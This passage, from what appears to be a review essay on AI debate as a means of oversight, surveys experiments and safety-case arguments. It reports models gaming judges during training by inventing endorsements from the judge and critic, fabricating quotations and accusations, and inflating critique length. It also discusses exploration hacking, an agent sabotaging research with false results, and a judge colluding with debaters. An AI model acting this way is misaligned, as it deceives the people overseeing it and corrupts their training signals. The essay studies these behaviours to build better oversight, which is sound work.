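| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
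| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The small differences in the other two rows could be due to chance.

Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10 points and hardly changed the share of right answers they rejected. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong answers the more important error to fix, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That may understate the harm of rejecting right answers. Many training methods compare an answer's reward with the average for the same question, so a right answer that earns nothing becomes less likely.

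Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. Suppose Bob says that Alice's program fails when its input is an empty list. His objection alone shows only that the two models disagree, so the judge needs to check whether he is right, for example by tracing the program on an empty list.

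In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, yet two pairings showed no gain. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. Because these two problems occurred together, the data can't show which one mattered. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

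In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. A developer who needs a label for one answer could therefore use a single critique and skip the later rebuttals.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

The critics in that experiment evaluated answers freely, whereas Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side. Debate made their human judges more accurate but didn't reliably help their model judges.

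| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes (p = .044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No (p = .068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < .01) |

Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already knew the relevant facts, so debate could add little. That can explain a small gain in accuracy but not a loss. Gemma ended up close to chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly by itself, so the debates must have led it to abandon many right answers. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell significantly under consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%.

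The researchers then put a false general belief about the topic into the judges' instructions. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These judges were partly playing a role. Their instructions told them to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds for good reasons. The results may reflect how each model resolves that conflict more than how it weighs arguments.

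Using panels of judges didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% as they deliberated. Deliberation improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models, from 58% to 64%. But those judges also had different invented personalities, so the cause of the improvement isn't clear.

### Training against a judge that never learns

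None of these 2026 experiments trained the debaters against the judge, but an August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did, using mathematics problems. A single model played both debaters, Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each. Alice reasoned privately, then wrote a solution with a final answer. Bob read her solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes.

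The model was trained to solve problems as Alice on about half of each batch and to criticise as Bob on the other half. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

In the debates, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure how accurate Alice and the judge were, not as rewards. For comparison, they also trained two versions of Alice without a critic. One got her reward from the same judge, and the other from a program that compared her answer with the correct one.

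To detect judge hacking, they tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The judge accepts $a$ of Alice's right answers and rejects $b$. It accepts $c$ of her wrong answers and rejects $d$. The result is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

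Suppose Alice answers 100 problems and gets 70 right. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. After Alice learns to sound convincing, it accepts all 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 84% to 73%, but its MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.27. The MCC is more informative because a judge that accepted every answer would still be right 70% of the time.

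### What debate changed

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Her accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to decline, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peaks differed less. Alice reached 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% when a program checked her answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the checker, since $(74.7-72.6)/(77.3-72.6) \approx 0.45$. This percentage is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues did only one training run with the checker, compared with four with debate and three with the judge alone. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but call that figure overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

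They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, and I think they are right. Someone who trains a model on questions without known answers can't see when its accuracy peaks, and so may train it for too long.

Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that posed as approval from the judge or Bob, which shows that the judge was rewarding such comments. They appeared in about 90% of her solutions after 30% of the training and in nearly all after 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated her steps.

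In one problem, a boss delivers letters numbered 1 to 9 during the day, and a secretary always types the newest one in the pile. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the letters left for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any of the first seven letters might be left, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. She then invented endorsements from Bob and the judge. The judge accepted 128, but letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

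With a real Bob, Alice stopped faking approval, but she still skipped steps. In one debate she found the minimum of an expression using a value the variables could never produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

Tricks for convincing a judge may generalize to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, Alice's ability to solve new problems fell more than her ability to convince the judge about them. They suggest this is because the judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

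### The limit on the critic's words

These benefits depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Kenton and colleagues set the limit at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward when he went over. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will hack the judge by default unless developers impose restrictions like this one.

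The judge already had instructions to assess only whether Alice's final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language, but Bob could still win by writing more. The word limit added a norm of conduct. Length doesn't make a critique less true, so this norm makes sense only because this judge was swayed by length.

Another norm of conduct failed because nothing enforced it. Some runs told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and others told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both. Early in training he often conceded when he found no fault, but later he rarely did, because conceding earned him almost no reward. Instead he looked for skipped steps or quibbled about the wording of the problem. Getting debaters to follow a norm probably requires a penalty for breaking it, like the one for exceeding the word limit.

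Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit keeps Bob from explaining them properly, even when a full explanation would help the judge. It is also unclear how much the limit contributes to debate's results, because unlimited critiques were tested only in preliminary runs. Debate training is also slower, partly because only half of each batch trains the model to solve problems.

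Other restrictions did harm. When Kenton and colleagues made Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, without a critic, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up the hacking, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. That is a bad sign for having judges simply reward whichever argument seems better.

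Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with worse results. The proposer's answers again became more accurate, but hacking grew worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were so easy that the proposer and critic had little left to learn about mathematics, though nobody seems to have tested this. They also mention a study by Gould and colleagues (2026) that imitated training by selecting the best of many candidate speeches. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting better critiques helped little.

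### Weaker judges and worse conduct

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a handicapped judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster when there was no critic. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. When she could reply, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals are useless, but Elasky and colleagues used stronger judges, and their debaters weren't learning from the verdicts.

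The debaters' behaviour became much worse. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and wrote his accusations in capital letters. Alice learned to answer in the same style. Yet her mathematics kept improving, because a fabricated objection can lose her a reward without making a wrong answer more rewarding than a right one.

Someone who only wants a model that solves mathematics problems might accept this. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so it has also practiced fabricating evidence. The accuracy figures don't show whether the fabrication carries over to other uses, and a verdict on the final answer alone doesn't directly penalize it.

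In a further test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training soon overrode the instruction, and Alice became about as accurate as without it. This is encouraging but mild evidence, as they acknowledge. Training a model to ignore an instruction may be much easier than removing a deceptive habit it learned in earlier training.

### Whether telling the truth pays

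The *agent score difference* is the score a debater can expect when arguing for the truth minus the score it can expect when arguing for a falsehood. The protocol favours truth-telling if the difference is positive, but training will push the debater towards lying if it is negative.

In the invented example of 100 problems, the judge at first accepted 90% of Alice's right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1, a right answer earned her 0.6 more on average than a wrong one. After the hacking, the judge accepted 100% of her right answers and 90% of her wrong ones, so the difference fell to 0.1. That gives Alice little reason to work for a right answer if a wrong one takes less effort. In this setting, the difference always has the same sign as the MCC.

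When each debater has an assigned side and a win is worth 1, the difference in average reward between the correct and incorrect sides is the judge's accuracy minus its error rate. In Carro and colleagues' debates, this difference is about 0.81 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 0.58 with Claude Sonnet 4. The verdicts these judges gave before reading the debates would have produced differences of 0.70 and 0.71, respectively. A large difference may therefore reflect what the judge already knew, so developers should compare it with the difference the judge would produce without a debate.

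A protocol can also reward truth-telling in one role and punish it in another. Suppose Alice's answer is right, and all eight votes will go to her if Bob, the critic, admits it. If a false objection wins him two votes, his reward is 0.25 for lying and zero for being honest. Developers could reward the critic for agreeing with a correct answer, much as Elasky and colleagues let both sides win, but the judge would have to know when the answer is correct. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, the debates did no better than training without a critic.

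They also tested whether Bob could learn to help by using the correct answers to reward him for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by criticising or supporting Alice. He improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for classifying her answers himself, he learned to do it reasonably well, so he could tell when she was wrong. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for him to learn how to convince it.

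## Whether different oversight tasks need different standards

Besides using debate verdicts for training, developers could use debate to keep a system from doing serious harm, and people could use it to decide whether to trust an answer or what to do when their values conflict. These uses differ in which mistakes are most harmful and in who has the *burden of proof*, meaning which side loses if neither proves its case. None of the works discussed here compares all four uses, so the answers in the table are inferences.

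| Use of the verdict | Costlier error | Burden of proof | If the debate is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling answers for training | Any mistake that debaters can learn to exploit | Whoever makes the disputed claim | No reward for that claim |
| Ruling out seriously harmful actions | Approving a harmful action | Whoever wants the action approved | The system doesn't act |
| Deciding whether to rely on an answer | Depends on the person's alternatives | Whoever offers the answer | The person doesn't rely on it, though it may be right |
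| Settling a question of value | Presenting one ranking of values as proven | Each side, for its factual claims | The judge reports what the sides disagree about |

### Labelling answers for training

Suppose an otherwise perfect judge reverses one verdict in five at random. Right answers still win 80% of the time, so Alice has a good reason to be right. A judge that is right 95% of the time can be worse for training if it always makes the same mistake, like the judge who misread the smudged receipt. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. This may understate the harm from random errors, which slow learning and can do lasting damage in some constructed examples from learnability theory.

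It matters less whether the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, because an equal rise in either error rate lowers the agent score difference by the same amount.

When training compares each reward with the average, leaving an undecided debate out has the same effect as giving it an average reward. If Alice usually earns 0.7 and a clear argument for a wrong answer would earn her 0.1, she does better by using obfuscated arguments to make the debate impossible to settle. Giving her nothing for an unsettled claim removes that incentive, but it sometimes punishes a right answer that she can't get the judge to understand. Bob needs a burden of proof for his objections too, or he will learn to raise ones that nobody can resolve.

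### Ruling out seriously harmful actions

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, describe what a developer would have to show before relying on debate for safety. In their scenario, an AI company has an agent do AI research, and the agent might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

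The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays well is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers.
3. It stays that way in use, because debate training continues.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim could fail because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out.

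For the second claim, they imagine a process far too large to run, in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on each line. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers as this process, and those answers have to be true. But people may know some truths only from having seen many examples. An experienced researcher can sense that a project will fail but be unable to break that judgement into steps for a judge to check. Such cases narrow the range of questions that debate can answer. Buhl and colleagues worry more about falsehoods that have convincing deductive arguments, for example because a word changes meaning between steps.

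The process also needs "good human input." In practice a model would imitate human judges, so people's verdicts must have limited systematic error and the imitation must not add much more. Nobody knows how low the error has to be. Researchers could test people on mathematics questions with known answers, but the results might not carry over to questions nobody can check. On those questions, researchers can only look for biases they already know about. One proposal is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. The imitating model might also misreport human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

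An undecided debate counts against the agent here. The developers run several debates on its finished paper and use the paper only if it passes them all. Suppose a false paper has a 30% chance of passing each debate and a sound one has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, five debates let through about 0.2% of false papers and 59% of sound ones. But a false paper that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge may pass all five. The developers' preferred protocol also returns no answer when small errors could overturn the conclusion, which is safe but unhelpful.

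A low average error rate is not enough to establish the fourth claim. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions in one run, and the agent averages one bad action per run of a thousand actions. If its errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. An agent trying to commit sabotage could instead make no errors in four runs and five in the next, which would keep the same average but succeed in 20% of runs. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs, but the developer also needs evidence about how they cluster within a run.

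Even if all four claims hold, debate limits how often the agent errs but doesn't rule out any particular harmful action. The argument works only where a few errors can't do serious harm, and it would not cover a one-time decision that can't be reversed. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques are not enough to make even this limited argument strong.

### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

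*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which a person questioning a single chatbot, with no opponent to challenge it, can reliably decide whether to accept a claim by carrying out checks whose error rates have known limits. The person sets separate limits on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one.

In the paper's running example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, draws one at random and compares the relevant entries with the records. If the organiser finds that Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the organiser rejects the claim. A pass is only weak evidence for the claim, because there may be a conflict involving a requirement that the organiser didn't check.

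Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. Even if every botched check counts as a pass, a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and divides it by $\bar q$ after every pass. To accept false claims at most 5% of the time, the person waits until the score reaches 20 before accepting a claim. The 5% limit holds however the model adapts its answers. Questions used only for clarification don't add to the score.

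More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. The paper illustrates this with a claim about the product of two matrices. Multiplying them again is an exact test, but under the paper's assumptions about human error, a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. The alternative is five quick checks with random vectors, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly. A wrong product passes all five at most 3.3% of the time, and a right one at least 91% of the time. The five checks therefore meet limits of 5% for accepting a wrong product and 10% for rejecting a right one, while the exact test exceeds the first limit. If redoing the multiplication is less taxing than the paper assumes, the exact test meets both.

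Sometimes the review needed is too long to be feasible. With 100 requirements and an organiser who does each check correctly 90% of the time, accepting the schedule takes more than 300 passes. An organiser who has time for only 20 has to reject it, even though nothing has shown a conflict. An opponent would help most in this situation, because Bob could point straight to Lee's two sessions.

The probability that an accepted claim is true depends on both the limits and how often the model's claims are true to begin with. In the matrix example, a right product is at least 28 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If half of the model's products are right, about 97% of the accepted ones are right, but if only one in ten is right, that falls to about 76%.

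The paper includes no human study, and its simulations between models don't use checks with known error rates. The simulations do show how unreliable acceptance can be without such checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of another model's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that the other model never revised. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

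### Questions of value

Suppose a patch would cut a hospital's software crashes from ten a day to two, but also send patient records to the vendor. Alice wants to install it and Bob doesn't. A judge can find out how often the software will crash and which records the vendor will see. If Alice and Bob agree on those facts and still disagree about how much privacy is worth, there may be no correct verdict.

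Both previous approaches exclude such cases. Buhl and colleagues restrict their agent to questions without value judgements, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers no guarantees for contested judgements.

The judge can still get the facts wrong or misreport what the people affected care about. It may be worse for the judge to announce that reliability outweighs privacy as if the debate had proved it, especially if the verdict is a training reward, because the model then learns the judge's priorities. Each side should have to prove the factual claims it makes for its values, but not the values themselves. The judge might usefully conclude that the hospital should install the patch if it prefers eight fewer crashes a day to keeping the records private. If the hospital has to decide by tonight, someone with the authority to choose should make the decision.

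### Joint inquiry

A contest may not be the best format for a debate about values if neither side can be declared right. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) propose that people and AI systems reason together in *inquiry* dialogues, one of Walton's dialogue types. They reject persuasion dialogues because these are zero-sum, while joint reasoning is meant to be cooperative. In a persuasion dialogue, each party also builds its own arguments and can't attack them. In an inquiry, one party may supply the premise that completes the other's argument, and anyone who notices a flaw in their own argument should point it out.

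In one of their examples, a person proposes making abortion illegal. The AI asks why, and the person appeals to a right to life. The AI points out that a ban would violate a woman's right to choose, and the person replies that the right to life comes first. This preference settles the conflict between the two arguments, so the proposal stands. When the AI asks for a reason for the preference, the proposal stops standing until the person gives one. The burden of proof moves with each challenge. Later the AI could ask about the death penalty and, if the person supports it, point out the tension with a right to life that all humans have. The person might then refine the principle.

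Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the AI to explore ethical positions with the person rather than argue for one. This is hard to guarantee, because whoever chooses the questions can steer the answers. In their example, the AI is asked for good and bad consequences and cites studies showing that the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. A person who saw only those studies would hear one side. The researchers also assume that participants are honest and say everything the rules invite them to say. Debate includes an opponent because developers can't assume this. Their paper proposes research and reports no experiment.

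### Disagreement Resolution

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In Disagreement Resolution, each model listed the points in conflict, judged which argument was stronger on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model then checked whether the shared reasoning was coherent, and could overrule it.

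| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The last row of the table suggests that the weaker model might have deferred to the stronger one, so Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model started right about half the time. In that version, Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 comparisons and debate averaged 42%. That is good evidence that these models reasoned better when they worked together than when they debated. The advantage disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate.

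However, the judge hardly verified anything. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed on 607 questions, and the judge gave a different answer on only two of them. The agreed answers were right only about 63% of the time, and the reported accuracies imply that the judge approved at least 215 wrong ones.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and warn that models may agree on something false. They didn't train the models on the judge's verdicts. Such training could make the problem worse. If the judge approves almost any agreement, two models that share the reward can earn it by agreeing on anything, whereas in a zero-sum debate at least one of them gains by objecting.

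### One standard with different thresholds

Most of these differences have a simpler explanation. Perhaps the judge should always report a probability and only the threshold for acting on it should vary, as it does between civil and criminal courts. If a wrong acceptance costs $C_a$ and a wrong rejection costs $C_r$, accepting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

$$\frac{C_a}{C_a + C_r}.$$

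Suppose the judge is 80% sure of an answer. The hospital in the earlier example requires 75% confidence, so it should accept the answer. A developer who considers a harmful approval 999 times as bad as a needless refusal requires 99.9%, so it should refuse. A training algorithm can use the 0.8 as the reward, without a threshold. On this reading, a burden of proof is a threshold above 50%, and a debate is undecided if it leaves the probability below that threshold.

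The same reading explains the judge in Disagreement Resolution. A judge that would be right 20% of the time on its own should adopt an agreed answer that is right 63% of the time. It should also report the 63% probability, so that a developer checking for sabotage knows to ignore the agreement. This reading can address much of the safety case's concern with worst cases, because the possibility that a hostile system chose the paper is a reason to lower the probability.

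This reading is hard to apply to training, because no threshold would make Demski's judge withhold Alice's reward when she refuses to explain a total that is probably right. A defender of the reading can say that the judge should report the probability and leave the developer to add penalties for refusing to explain. That seems right, but then the epistemic standard only partly determines the reward.

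Questions of value pose a different problem. Alice and Bob can accept every fact about the patch and still disagree, so the judge can't decide whose priorities to adopt by gathering more evidence about crashes or records. Someone who believes that such questions have true answers could assign probabilities to those answers too, but developers would have no answer key to check whether a judge who reports 80% is right 80% of the time.
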